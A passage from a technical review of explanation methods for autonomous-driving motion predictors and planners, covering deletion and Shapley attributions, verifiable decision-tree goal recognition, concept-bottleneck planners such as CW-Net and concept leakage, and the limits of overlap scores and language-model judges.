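| Irrelevant road users, as many as there were relevant ones | 0.051 m |
| Road users that did not move | 0.089 m |

Deleting the same number of irrelevant road users had about a third of the effect of deleting the relevant ones, so the predictors did distinguish between them to some extent. The second row is harder to interpret because removing 87% of road users left many scenes nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that one possible cause of the changes is that the predictors had seen few such scenes in training.

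### An objection to deleting groups

*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) argues that some of the supposedly irrelevant road users do affect the ego vehicle's path. Labellers had instructions to ignore indirect influence. If the ego vehicle was last in a queue of cars, they marked only the car directly in front as relevant, although braking by the first car could eventually affect the ego vehicle.

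Rahimi and colleagues also object to deleting everyone at once, because the labellers judged road users individually. Removing several people can make a difference even when removing any one of them would not. If three pedestrians are standing across a path, removing one leaves the path blocked, but removing all three opens it. The researchers tested this by simulating crowds of 8 to 18 pedestrians who avoid collisions by fixed rules, then rerunning the simulation without some of them. The target pedestrian often took a different path when more than two individually irrelevant neighbours were removed.

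If the true path changes, then a predictor that changes its forecast is right to do so, and a comparison with the old path counts this against it. The deletion test would therefore make predictors look more fragile than they are. (One sentence in the paper puts the bias the other way round, but the argument and the results support this direction.)

The simulator also provided the true effect of removing each neighbour, which nobody can observe on a real road, and the researchers compared it with the change in the forecast. Depending on the model, the average mismatch was 0.024 to 0.049 for irrelevant neighbours and 0.33 to 0.72 for relevant ones. The predictors tended to underestimate influence, especially when it reached the target through another road user. The low mismatch for irrelevant neighbours is weaker evidence than it looks, because a predictor that ignored every neighbour would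 also score almost perfectly on them.

The simulated pedestrians follow much simpler rules than drivers, so the experiment can't show how much of the 0.131 metres came from this problem. It does show that researchers can't assume the recorded path is still correct after they delete most of the traffic.

### What the human labels can establish

*Causal Agents* labels the road users that should matter to a driver, whereas deleting road users from the input shows which ones the predictor relied on. When the two differ, the explanation may still be faithful, and the difference is useful information about the predictor.

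| | Deleting the road user changes the forecast | Deleting the road user changes nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labellers marked it | The predictor uses what a driver would use | The predictor may be missing an influence, or finding the same information elsewhere |
| Labellers did not mark it | The predictor may be relying on something a driver would ignore, or the labellers missed an indirect influence | The predictor and the labellers agree |

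In *Towards Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Representations*, Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2022) built a predictor for other vehicles in nuScenes and examined which links in its graph carried the most weight. Some of the most heavily weighted links led to people and vehicles that stood along the edge of the road and took little part in the scene. The map contained only lane centre lines, so the predictor may have used these bystanders to infer where the road ended.

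Roelofs and colleagues suspect something similar in their own models, even though those models received detailed maps. In some scenes, the forecast for the ego vehicle broke the rules of the road layout after the bystanders were removed.

A benchmark that scored attributions against the human labels would penalize those that gave the bystanders a high value. A developer could raise the score by choosing a method that hid the bystanders, but the predictor would still fail on an empty street. Changing the predictor would be better. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly deleted stationary road users during training, the average change in one model's minADE fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, and its ordinary error also fell.

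### Newer predictors

*Scene-Aware Explainable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied almost the same Shapley method to a diffusion model, a more recent kind of predictor that refines random noise into trajectories. On the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the map had the highest Shapley value, followed by traffic signals, neighbours and the target's own past. Makansi and colleagues, by contrast, had found that predictors relied almost entirely on the target's past.

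The two results aren't directly comparable, since the model and the data both changed, and Liu and colleagues included the map and signals among the inputs they scored. But a second experiment also suggests that neighbours mattered. Removing the part of the network that processes them raised the average error by about a fifth, from 0.850 to 1.025 metres.

The low value for past motion is odd. Liu and colleagues explain that the map makes past motion redundant, but a map can't show how fast a car is going. They also take the ranking's agreement with human driving experience as a sign that the model has learned properly. This agreement makes the ranking plausible but doesn't show that it was calculated correctly.

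Engineers can also look inside a newer predictor instead of changing its inputs. In *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?* (December 2025), Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues did this with a small version of Wayformer, one of the designs Roelofs and colleagues had tested. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the predictor's internal description of a scene as 49,152 features, with at most 128 active at a time. To guess what a feature represented, they looked at the scenes that activated it most strongly. All the examples they show for feature 6958 are left turns.

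When they increased that feature in randomly chosen scenes, the forecasts for the target (which they also call the ego vehicle) shifted towards a left turn. This is much better evidence than a list of similar scenes, because it shows that the feature can change the forecast. To find out whether the predictor needs the feature to forecast ordinary left turns, they would also have to reduce it in scenes where the predictor already forecasts a left turn.

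Motzkus and colleagues write that researchers still rarely apply explanation methods to leading predictors. There is some evidence that newer predictors use information about neighbouring road users more than those of 2021 did, but because so few models have been studied, we can't assume this is true of any particular predictor.

### Responsibility towards other drivers

A high value for a neighbour doesn't show what kind of influence the predictor has learned. The target might be yielding to the neighbour or trying to get past first. *Interpretable Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles via Counterfactual Responsibility* (Hsu, Leung and colleagues, 2023) adds a relevant quantity, responsibility, which it defines as how much a road user considers the welfare of others. The paper estimates responsibility by counterfactual reasoning, which compares what happened with what could have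 happened.

For example, a van driver who waits for a faster car to pass, rather than pulling out and making it brake, gives up some progress for the other driver's benefit. The method calculates a sequence of such values, sorts them into levels and connects the levels to an existing trajectory predictor. Hsu and colleagues tested it on nuScenes and report that the forecasts became interpretable while staying accurate. They also use the values to analyse recorded traffic.

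A planner could use a low level as a warning that the van may not yield. But using it to judge the driver requires assumptions about what the driver could see and do. A driver who never noticed the faster car would look as irresponsible as one who noticed it and didn't care.

### Causal effects in the lane-change model

*From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving*, whose predictor learns a graph of influences between 47 categories, estimates the effect of changing one category while allowing for shared causes. Its researchers trained on 450,000 samples from the German highD recordings and tested on 150,000 from other recordings. They calculate

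effect = P(manoeuvre | do(X = x′)) − P(manoeuvre | do(X = x))

where "do" means setting a category to a chosen value instead of waiting for it to occur. If dense traffic makes both short gaps and lane changes more common, for instance, the calculation compares cases with equally dense traffic. The table gives effects on the probability of a lane change in either direction.

| Change | Effect | Effect of a random substitute | Effect with 80% of the data |
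| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sideways motion: centred to moving right | 0.498 | −0.001 | 0.505 |
| Time to collision with the vehicle ahead: moving apart fast to critical | 0.451 | 0.002 | 0.445 |
| Target's speed compared with the vehicle ahead: similar to much faster | 0.379 | 0.000 | 0.370 |

The estimates are very stable, but the first row may partly reflect manoeuvres that had already begun. The researchers tested this by shifting the forecast back to the time before any sideways motion. The effects of sideways velocity and acceleration, which had been around 0.4 to 0.6, fell to between 0.07 and 0.09. Removing both from the model then lowered its F1 score for the last second before the motion began only from 78.5% to 78.1%. An attribution for the lane-change predictor can therefore be wrong by a factor of five or more if it was calculated for a different moment.

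The effects also depend on the learned graph and on the thresholds between categories. For example, times to collision of 3.9 and 4.1 seconds fall into different categories, while 5 and 14 seconds fall into the same one. The graph explains only its own forecasts, so it would be just a surrogate for a separate neural network.

### Why faithfulness tests disagree

A common way to test attributions is to make several changes to the input and compare what the attributions imply with what happens. Infidelity is the average squared difference:

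infidelity = average of (change implied by the attributions − actual change)²

A lower score is better. For the two slow cars, one could test the Shapley values of 0.8 and 0.6 metres against the simpler attributions of 0.4 and 0.2 metres from removing one car at a time.

| Change to the input | Actual rise in error | Rise implied by Shapley values | Rise implied by single removals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
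| Remove A | 0.4 m | 0.8 m | 0.4 m |
| Remove B | 0.2 m | 0.6 m | 0.2 m |
| Remove both | 1.4 m | 1.4 m | 0.6 m |

With all three changes, the infidelity is 0.107 for the Shapley values and 0.213 for the single removals, so the Shapley values score better. Without the last row, it is 0.16 for the Shapley values and zero for the single removals, which reverses the order even though the predictor and the attributions are the same. The choice between removing road users one at a time and in groups, which caused the problem with *Causal Agents*, also determines which explanation looks more faithful.

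Carrasco Limeros and colleagues use two other criteria, both of which start from a list of important inputs. Fidelity+ is the share of cases in which removing those inputs changes the prediction, and higher is better. Fidelity− is the share in which keeping only those inputs changes the prediction, and lower is better. A predicted trajectory nearly always moves a little, so a tester has to decide how much movement counts as a change, or measure the movement in metres.

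In an invented example, a target is behind two slow trucks that provide the predictor with nearly the same information, and a car in the left lane provides information that the trucks don't. In one explanation, the first truck is the most important road user, and in another, it is the car.

| Explanation names | Forecast moves when it is removed | Forecast moves when only it is kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
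| The first truck | 0.1 m | 0.8 m |
| The car on the left | 0.7 m | 1.6 m |

The removal test ranks the car higher because the second truck makes up for the loss of the first. The test of keeping only one input ranks the truck higher because the truck by itself gets closer to the full forecast. Saying that the predictor relied on an input can reasonably mean either that the input was necessary, which the removal test measures, or that it was sufficient, which the other test measures.

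Some explanation methods have a built-in advantage on Fidelity−. GNNExplainer, which Carrasco Limeros and colleagues compared with their predictor's own weights, searches for a small part of the graph that preserves the original forecast, which is close to what Fidelity− measures. A good Fidelity− score is therefore less impressive for GNNExplainer than a good score on the removal test.

### What an auditor can conclude

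An auditor can use an attribution to establish that, in one scene and with one version of the software, a specific change to the input had a measured effect. This is only useful if the record includes what the developer removed, what replaced it, whether this also removed other road users, whether the number measures a change in the forecast or in its error, and, if the attribution concerns one of several possible futures, which one. In one scene at a T-junction, Carrasco Limeros and colleagues found that crossing pedestrians mattered most to a forecast right turn, while surrounding cars mattered more to the alternative of going straight.

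Suppose the predictor in the Phoenix collisions had given the tow truck a high value. The auditor could conclude that the tow truck affected the forecast for the pickup, but not that the predictor modeled towing. It might have treated the tow truck as an obstacle or as a sign of where the lane was. The auditor would need to change the scene further to distinguish these possibilities.

Even if the value is near zero, the predictor may respond to the tow truck in other scenes, and the tow truck could still have influenced the pickup. Another input may have contained the same information. The auditor would have to remove related inputs together and repeat the test in other scenes.

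Attributions are better at refuting a claim than at confirming one. For example, a developer might claim in a safety case that the predictor anticipates how drivers react to each other. If real neighbours contribute no more than random ones across thousands of varied interactive scenes, the auditor has good grounds to reject that claim. The forecasts may still be accurate enough to use, but the developer would need a different argument for why they will stay accurate when another driver forces the target to do something new.

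## Predictors and planners that compute their output from the explanation

An engineer who measures attributions is working out afterwards what a finished predictor relied on. Developers can instead build the explanation into the calculation. The model turns the scene x into an explanation e, then calculates its output y from e:

e = g(x), then y = f(e)

If f receives only the explanation e, the scene can affect the output only through e, so the explanation can't be a separate account added afterwards. Writing the explanation before the output doesn't guarantee this. LC-LLM, the language model that forecasts motorway lane changes, writes its explanation first, but it can still use the full scene description while generating the forecast, so the forecast need not depend on the explanation.

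The guarantee covers only f. The model can still get the scene wrong in the first step, and an entry in e can contain information that its name doesn't suggest.

### GRIT: a goal from a decision tree

*GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) predicts another vehicle's goal, such as a particular exit from a junction. It starts with the goals the vehicle can legally reach on the map. For each goal, it calculates nine features: the length of the path to the goal, whether the vehicle is in the correct lane for it, the vehicle's speed, acceleration and angle in its lane, and the distance and speed of both the vehicle in front and any oncoming vehicle. A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about these features, then gives the goal a likelihood.

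At a T-junction called Heckstrasse, a vehicle coming from the west can go straight on or turn left. The tree for going straight on starts at 0.5 and multiplies by a weight after each answer. In one published example, there are two questions:

1. Is the vehicle in the correct lane for going straight on? Yes, so 0.5 × 1.97 = 0.985.
2. Is it angled more than 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) to the left? Yes, so 0.985 × 0.30 = 0.296.

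The published likelihood is 0.291, and the difference comes from rounding the weights. The weights come from counting vehicles in the training data. About 29% of the vehicles with these two answers went straight on, after an adjustment that gives equal total weight to vehicles that went straight on and vehicles that didn't.

GRIT then combines the likelihoods by Bayes' rule, using a prior for each goal that reflects how common it was in the training data. The published figures for another case at this junction imply priors of about 0.83 for going straight on and 0.17 for turning left. Suppose, for illustration, that the tree for turning left gives a likelihood of 0.9. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.291 × 0.83 = 0.24 for going straight on and 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.15 for turning left, so after normalisation going straight on has a probability of 61%. The vehicle's angle favours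 a left turn, but going straight on is still more probable because most vehicles do so. The explanation that Brewitt and colleagues extract from the tree mentions only the lane and the angle, so a complete explanation would also need to include the prior.

### Proving what a tree can and can't predict

A tree is simple enough to translate into logic, so a program called a solver can check whether a claim about it holds for every possible input. The solver searches for a combination of feature values that would break the claim, without trying the inputs one at a time. If it proves that no such combination exists, the claim is true. Brewitt and colleagues used a solver called Z3, which took an average of 65 milliseconds per tree.

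They proved that GRIT always rates "turn left" as the most probable goal for a vehicle in the left-turn lane at Heckstrasse. The equivalent claim for the straight-on lane failed. The solver's counterexample was a vehicle in that lane, 78 metres from the straight-on goal and angled slightly to the left, to which GRIT gives an 80% probability of turning left. The researchers consider this forecast reasonable because the vehicle is slow and decelerating. But its speed is 0 and its acceleration is −1, a combination a real car could have only at the instant it stops. The solver does not account for which combinations occur in traffic, so a proof may fail because of a situation that never occurs on the road. The researchers then proved a weaker claim, that a vehicle in the straight-on lane always has a probability above 0.2 of going straight on, which the counterexample narrowly satisfies with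 a probability of 0.2014.

GRIT has 47 trees across four locations. For 43 of them, the solver proved that being in the correct lane never makes a goal less likely if everything else stays the same. The solver also checked a claim about stopped vehicles that would have to cross an oncoming lane to reach their goal. An oncoming vehicle should never make that goal less likely, because it explains the stop. This held for 44 trees, but the formula checked is much narrower than the claim. It compares an oncoming distance of 20 metres with one of 100 metres and fixes the distance and speed of the vehicle in front, so an auditor would need to read the formula to know what the proof covers.

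An LSTM was the most accurate predictor in the comparison. GRIT did about as well at two junctions and slightly worse at a third junction and a roundabout. Brewitt and colleagues suggest that the LSTM may use information in the raw trajectory that the nine features leave out.

GRIT's limited coverage is a bigger drawback. The researchers marked the possible goals by hand and discarded any vehicle that reached none of them, so the results exclude drivers who park partway along the road. GRIT would have to divide the probability for such a driver among the exits. Each tree also works only at the location where it was trained.

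*Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) introduces a successor, OGRIT, which has one tree for each type of goal, such as leaving a roundabout, and reuses it at different locations. Some of its features record when something hides an area where another vehicle could be. An explanation can therefore include that the ego vehicle could not see whether anything was coming, which is the sort of fact an auditor needed about the hidden front section of the bus in San Francisco. For a junction where a vehicle can go straight on or turn left, the solver proved that hiding the oncoming traffic never makes the forecast more certain. An LSTM was again more accurate overall. The list of goal types may be incomplete, and the paper suggests reporting the goal as "unknown" when every likelihood is low.

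### SAM-LLM: a path from four numbers

A goal doesn't include timing, which the planner overtaking on the German motorway needed most. *SAM-LLM* (Cao, Shi and Xu, 2025) fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B to describe a lane change with four physical quantities, which a formula then turns into a path. "SAM" stands for the sinusoidal acceleration model, an older description of how drivers change lanes.

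| Parameter | Stated meaning | Typical value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W | Sideways distance of the lane change | 3.5 to 4.0 m |
| D | Duration of the lane change | 3 to 6 s |
| v₀ | Sideways speed when the vehicle crosses the lane line | Varies |
| Δvₓ | Change in forward speed during the lane change | Varies |

Counting time t from the moment the vehicle crosses the line, its sideways position and forward speed are

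y(t) = v₀t + ((W − 2v₀D) / π) × sin(πt / 2D)

vₓ(t) = vₓ(0) + Δvₓ × t / D

These parameters could go straight into a planner's "when" field. If D is 4 seconds, the planner can use that as how long the manoeuvre should last, instead of calculating it from a list of positions.

But the equation doesn't match the stated meanings. With W = 3.6 metres, D = 4 seconds and v₀ = 1 metre per second, for example, the sideways speed (the derivative of y(t)) is W/(2D) = 0.45 metres per second at the start and 1 metre per second after 4 seconds. So v₀ is the sideways speed at the end of the lane change, when the car should have stopped moving sideways. Cao and colleagues also state that the sideways acceleration is zero at both ends, but in this equation it is zero only at the start. This may be a misprint that isn't in their software. If the software does use this equation, an engineer who took v₀ as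 the speed at the lane line would be wrong, even though the software calculated the path from v₀.

The researchers compared SAM-LLM with two versions of LC-LLM built on the same language model, one forecasting 4 positions and the other 20. The test used 2,766 samples from the highD recordings. The overall LC-LLM accuracies below are weighted averages of the results for each intention.

| | LC-LLM, 4 positions | LC-LLM, 20 positions | SAM-LLM |
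| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct intention | 98.59% | 98.77% | 98.73% |
| Sideways error after 4 s, left change | 0.39 m | 0.42 m | 0.37 m |
| Sideways error after 4 s, right change | 0.38 m | 0.41 m | 0.35 m |
| Forward error after 4 s, left change | 2.34 m | 2.27 m | 2.63 m |
| Forward error after 4 s, right change | 1.80 m | 1.76 m | 2.46 m |
| Processing time | 916 ms | 1,628 ms | 747 ms |

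SAM-LLM and the 4-position and 20-position versions of LC-LLM predict intentions about equally well. Cao and colleagues call SAM-LLM's accuracy state of the art, but the 20-position version got one more sample right. SAM-LLM's sideways error is slightly lower, but its forward error is clearly higher, exceeding the 4-position version's by 37% on right lane changes. In SAM-LLM's formula, forward speed changes at a steady rate, whereas real drivers may speed up or slow down unevenly.

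SAM-LLM's accuracy for intentions is high because it forecasts a lane change from the moment the vehicle crosses the line, whereas Peng and colleagues tested the original LC-LLM up to four seconds earlier. On the motorway, a forecast at the line would reach the ego vehicle after the other car had begun to cut in.

The four numbers fully determine the path but don't show why the vehicle will take it. SAM-LLM gives reasons in the same kind of text as LC-LLM, and it also learned to write that text from rule-generated labels. Cao and colleagues call the text a "direct justification" for the forecast. But the formula doesn't use the text, and as with LC-LLM, the forecast need not depend on it. When SAM-LLM forecasts that a vehicle will keep its lane, it outputs ordinary coordinates, so two-thirds of the test samples have no physical parameters.

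### CW-Net: a plan from named concepts

The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, explains the ego vehicle's plan, not a forecast of another road user's motion. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, a 2024 preprint by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, introduced the network. The team published a later version in *Nature* in September 2026.

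The original planner is a neural network that summarises the car's surroundings from sensor data and then scores possible trajectories. CW-Net adds a classifier between these two steps. The classifier turns the summary into values for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the final part of the planner scores the trajectories from those values alone. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples with several labelled concepts in each scene. They also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions.

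CW-Net's concepts are part of the calculation behind the car's plan only when CW-Net drives the car. When the original planner drives and CW-Net runs alongside, CW-Net is a surrogate, like the policy graph built from nuScenes recordings, and can misrepresent the planner it imitates. In one of the preprint's three situations on a real car, labelled CLOSE, Kenny and colleagues used a parallel version whose concepts did not affect the choice of trajectory, so the display in that situation is not guaranteed to be faithful.

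The loss in driving performance seems to be small. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the researchers behind CW-Net, reports a difference of less than 1% in a benchmark against leading driving algorithms. The preprint used nuPlan, a public benchmark for planners.

### A phantom vehicle and a real cyclist

The team deployed CW-Net on a Motional car with a safety driver. The car once stopped repeatedly near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. This false explanation still helped the engineers find the fault, because it led them to examine how the planner represented the scene rather than the cone. Tomov attributes the error to the planner's past training data. The display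 couldn't show what in the scene had triggered it, since the concepts explain only the computation that follows them.

The car also stopped consistently for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The concepts indicated that it hadn't. MIT News reports that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision, and that the car stopped only because its emergency braking took over. According to Tomov, the car as a whole had detected the cyclist properly, but the learned planner wasn't using that detection in its decisions. The safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist, and later analysis confirmed that the caution was justified.

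The cyclist case is the most convincing evidence for CW-Net, because the explanation contradicted the obvious interpretation of the event and turned out to be right. The case also contradicts Tomov's own claim that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it", since the car braked because of a backup system that doesn't use the concepts. The explanation covers only the learned planner, so an auditor would need a separate record of when the backup system intervened.

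### Did people predict the car better?

In the preprint's online study of 120 people, the explanations improved participants' predictions of the car's behaviour with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.58. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

The *Nature* version includes other studies. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) reports that one had 9 experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another, with 99 participants, compared the concepts with information about the car's speed and steering. MIT News describes online studies that used real driving situations from Las Vegas and found a significant improvement, but doesn't give its size. The preprint's figure of 1.58 doesn't apply to these studies, because the participants and comparisons were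 different.

Comparing the concepts with speed and steering is a good choice, because any extra information about what a car is doing might help people predict its behavior. But predicting correctly in an online study is easier than intervening in time at the wheel. The Rundown also makes this point, and says an important next step is to show that drivers get the insight early enough to act on it. Better predictions also don't show that the explanations are faithful.

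### Information beyond a concept's name

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful" and that this provides certain guarantees. It guarantees that the concept values determine the plan, but not that those values mean only what the concepts' names suggest.

Suppose that a planner has the concept "close to cyclist" but no concept for pedestrians. In 100 scenes without a cyclist, the car should brake for a pedestrian in 50 and carry on in the other 50. The classifier gives "close to cyclist" a value of 0.05 in 45 of the 50 scenes with a pedestrian and in 5 of the 50 without, and a value of 0.02 in the rest. If the final part of the planner learns to brake at 0.05 and carry on at 0.02, it will be right in 90 of the 100 scenes. A dashboard would correctly show "no cyclist" in all 100 scenes, and a passenger could not tell from it why the car braked.

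Researchers call this concept leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the correct output, c is the true yes-or-no label, ĉ is the numerical value, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the example, the label "no cyclist" leaves braking and carrying on equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Adding the numerical value reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the leakage is 0.53 bits.

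Concept values can leak information beyond the concepts they are named for, even if nobody designs the model to do this. Training rewards the final part of the model for good outputs, so it will use any helpful pattern in the values. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to soft values, such as probabilities, which preserve some of the structure of the original input. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) tried three ways to prevent it: training the concepts before the task, adding unnamed concepts to absorb the extra information, and making the concepts less correlated with each other. The soft values still encoded much more than the named concepts.

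GRIT avoids this problem because a fixed program calculates its features. The feature "distance to the vehicle in front" can only contain that distance, although the tree might use it as a sign of something else, such as heavy traffic. CW-Net gets its values from a learned classifier, so leakage is possible.

The preprint's figures are a reason to check for leakage. The part of CW-Net that ranks trajectories had an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.95, but the average F1 score for the concepts was only 0.31. Leakage would explain how the ranking can be so accurate when the concepts score so low, but so would the concepts being rare. For example, if a concept is present in 1% of scenes, and the classifier detects it in 80% of those and raises a false alarm in 3% of the rest, its F1 score is only about 0.34, although it is right in almost 97% of scenes.

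*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't make a model perform worse. It proposes a test that could separate the two explanations. Researchers take the concepts least related to the task and train two simple classifiers, one on the concepts' true labels and the other on the model's predicted values. If the predicted values are much more useful for the task than the true labels, the extra information has leaked in. For CW-Net, researchers could check how well its values for concepts that shouldn't affect braking predict whether the car brakes.

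A developer can remove much of the leakage by rounding each value to 0 or 1, as the hard concept models described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) do. In the example above, 0.05 and 0.02 would both become 0. Rounding also removes information the planner should have, because a 55% chance of a stopped vehicle ahead calls for a different response from a 99% chance.

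### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary because real lists of concepts are rarely complete. A list is complete only if, once its concepts are known, the input contains nothing more that would help with the task. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles, for instance, if its list omits "scales". In experiments on a dataset of bird photographs, models that limited leakage lost more accuracy when the list of concepts was shorter.

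Espinosa Zarlenga proposes judging a model by whether its output improves when a person replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones. Training a model to do well after such corrections can make the leakage benign, meaning that the model stays accurate and still improves when corrected.

This is a good argument for a model whose users want accurate answers and the ability to correct them, but it helps less with an audit. A planner could respond perfectly when someone changes "close to cyclist" from 0 to 1 and still use the difference between 0.02 and 0.05 to brake for pedestrians. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its output. But that model would at least perform badly where a concept was missing, which would help the developer find the gap.

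For the same reason, CW-Net's performance loss of less than 1% is ambiguous. It could mean that the concepts cover nearly everything the planner needs, or that their values also carry information beyond the concepts themselves. MIT News mentions adding more concepts as future work, so the list is probably incomplete. Until someone measures this leakage, Motional could test a narrower claim, such as that setting "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero makes the car drive on past where the cone stood.

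## Scoring explanations against ground truth

Setting one of CW-Net's concepts to zero and watching what the car does would test the model itself. Most published scores come from an easier comparison, in which researchers measure how closely an explanation agrees with a reference they call the ground truth. They use five kinds of reference.

| Reference | Example | What agreement shows | What can still be wrong |
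| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The recorded future | Where the van went | The forecast manoeuvre and timing came true | The reason |
| Annotated scene facts | A label saying that the light was red | The explanation describes the road correctly | Whether the fact mattered |
| Human-written reasons | An observer's sentence about why a car slowed | Someone watching would give a similar reason | The driver's motive |
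| Rule-made labels | "Left front free" in LC-LLM's training data | The model learned the rule | Whether the rule fits the driver |
| Text from another language model | GPT-4's answers in WOMD-Reasoning | The two models write similar reasons | Both models may make the same mistake |

None of these references shows what the predictor relied on. The explanation "The van will merge because its lane ends" gets the same score against each reference whether the predictor used the map or only the van's sideways drift.

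*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested a similar point on image classifiers rather than driving models. The classifiers had to recognise clothes pasted onto photographs, and the researchers planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner, that often went with the right answer. Training the classifiers to produce attributions that matched the outline of the clothes improved the match by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy without the help of the shortcut improved by at most 1.6 points, so the classifiers' behaviour had hardly changed even though their explanations looked much more like a person's reasons.

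Scene facts are the easiest of these references to trust because anyone can check them against the video. But BDD-OIA, a dataset that Kuznietsov and colleagues describe in their review, labels the objects that influence a driving decision, so its references mix visible facts with the annotators' opinions about which objects mattered.

### Reasons written by observers

Scoring driving explanations against human reasons goes back largely to BDD-X, a dataset covering 77 hours of dashcam video that Kim and colleagues published in 2018. They asked online workers who knew US driving rules to imagine they were driving instructors, then write what the driver did in one box and why in another. The workers could rewind the video, so they often knew what happened next when they wrote the reason.

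Two workers annotated each of 998 videos. Kim and colleagues took 165 clips for which both workers had described the action in identical words and compared their reasons using CIDEr, a score for shared words and phrases that gives less weight to common ones. The reasons scored 200.72 on average. A reason taken from a different video with the same action scored 136.72, so someone who knew only the car's action, such as stopping, could score about two-thirds as high as someone who had watched the clip.

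People didn't reliably rate explanations with higher overlap as better. One version of the researchers' model generated its explanations from the same image regions that its driving controller attended to. It had a CIDEr score of 66.09, against 61.99 for a version without that link. But human judges rated 62.4% of its explanations correct, against 64.0% for the unlinked version. The difference is only four clips out of 250, which suggests that the judges saw no improvement.

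*Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) introduces SAX, a dataset of 9.5 hours of driving in London with commentary spoken by the drivers as they drove, rather than by observers. The drivers were at least describing their own actions, and they could not know what would happen next. Their commentary is less detailed than BDD-X's, with a vocabulary of 34 words compared with 1,668 for the reasons in BDD-X's training data.

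### Left and right in an overlap score

Overlap scores come from research on translation and summarisation. BLEU counts the runs of up to four words that a text shares with the reference, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. Neither score accounts for what the words mean for a car.

Suppose the reference explanation for the ego vehicle's manoeuvre is "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side."

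| Model's explanation | Words shared | Word pairs shared | BLEU (up to four words) | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side" | 11 of 11 | 6 of 10 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| "Move left past a lorry parked on the right" | 3 of 9 | 1 of 8 | 0 | 0.30 |

The explanation with left and right exchanged would steer the car into the truck, and it scores far higher than a correct paraphrase.

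Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, found a milder form of this in practice. DriveLM, a model fine-tuned on driving questions in the same format as the test, had the highest ROUGE-L score on prediction questions, but a language-model judge gave higher scores to two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the largest Qwen2-VL. Xie and colleagues attribute DriveLM's ROUGE-L lead mainly to learning the answer template. *X-Blocks* found that the reasons in BDD-X also use a limited set of grammatical patterns, which a model could learn without learning when each reason applies.

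### Language models as judges

A language-model judge receives the reference, the explanation and a scoring guide, and returns a numerical score. It can recognise that "lorry" and "truck" mean the same thing, which makes it a clear improvement on counting matching words. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which introduces a driving model, uses judges for free-form answers and applies the same judge to every model on a given benchmark. This keeps the conditions equal, but any bias the judge has towards one model's style will affect the whole comparison.

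The scoring guide determines what a score means. Xie and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to score answers from 0 to 100. For open questions about the scene, their guide gives 20 points for matching the action, 20 for matching the motion, 15 for suiting the driving context and 15 for awareness of the situation. A false answer can still earn all of the other 30 points, which are for clarity, brevity and grammar.

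The judge's score also depends on what the prompt includes. In one published example, the reference answer was to keep the same speed, but the model recommended slowing down or stopping for a turning truck. Given the scoring guide, the reference and the model's answer, the judge awarded 86 points, including 35 out of 40 for the accuracy of the action. Adding the question to the prompt lowered the total to 65, and adding a description of the objects lowered it to 60. The judge still gave half marks for the action, although it contradicted the reference.

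Language-model judges also tend to give higher scores to long answers and to answers written by related models. Using judges from different developers can reduce the bias towards related models, but not a bias that all the judges share.

How well language models agree with people depends on the task. In *X-Blocks*, an ensemble of language models sorted the reasons in BDD-X into 32 categories, such as the kind of traffic situation involved, and matched human labels 91.45% of the time. This figure doesn't apply to judgements of quality, because deciding that a sentence is about a traffic light is much easier than deciding whether the light was the reason for stopping.

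### DriveBench and the missing images

DriveBench, a benchmark by Xie and colleagues, tests whether the answers of vision-language models depend on what the cameras show. It uses 200 moments from nuScenes driving recordings. The researchers damaged the images in 15 ways, including fog, darkness, water on the lens, failed cameras, motion blur and transmission errors. In another condition, they replaced the images with black frames, so the models had only the text of the question. They tested 12 models, two of them specialised for driving.

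The table gives the judge's scores with normal and with black images. The averages are calculated from the scores published for each model.

| Questions | Number | 12 models, images | 12 models, no images | GPT-4o, images | GPT-4o, no images |
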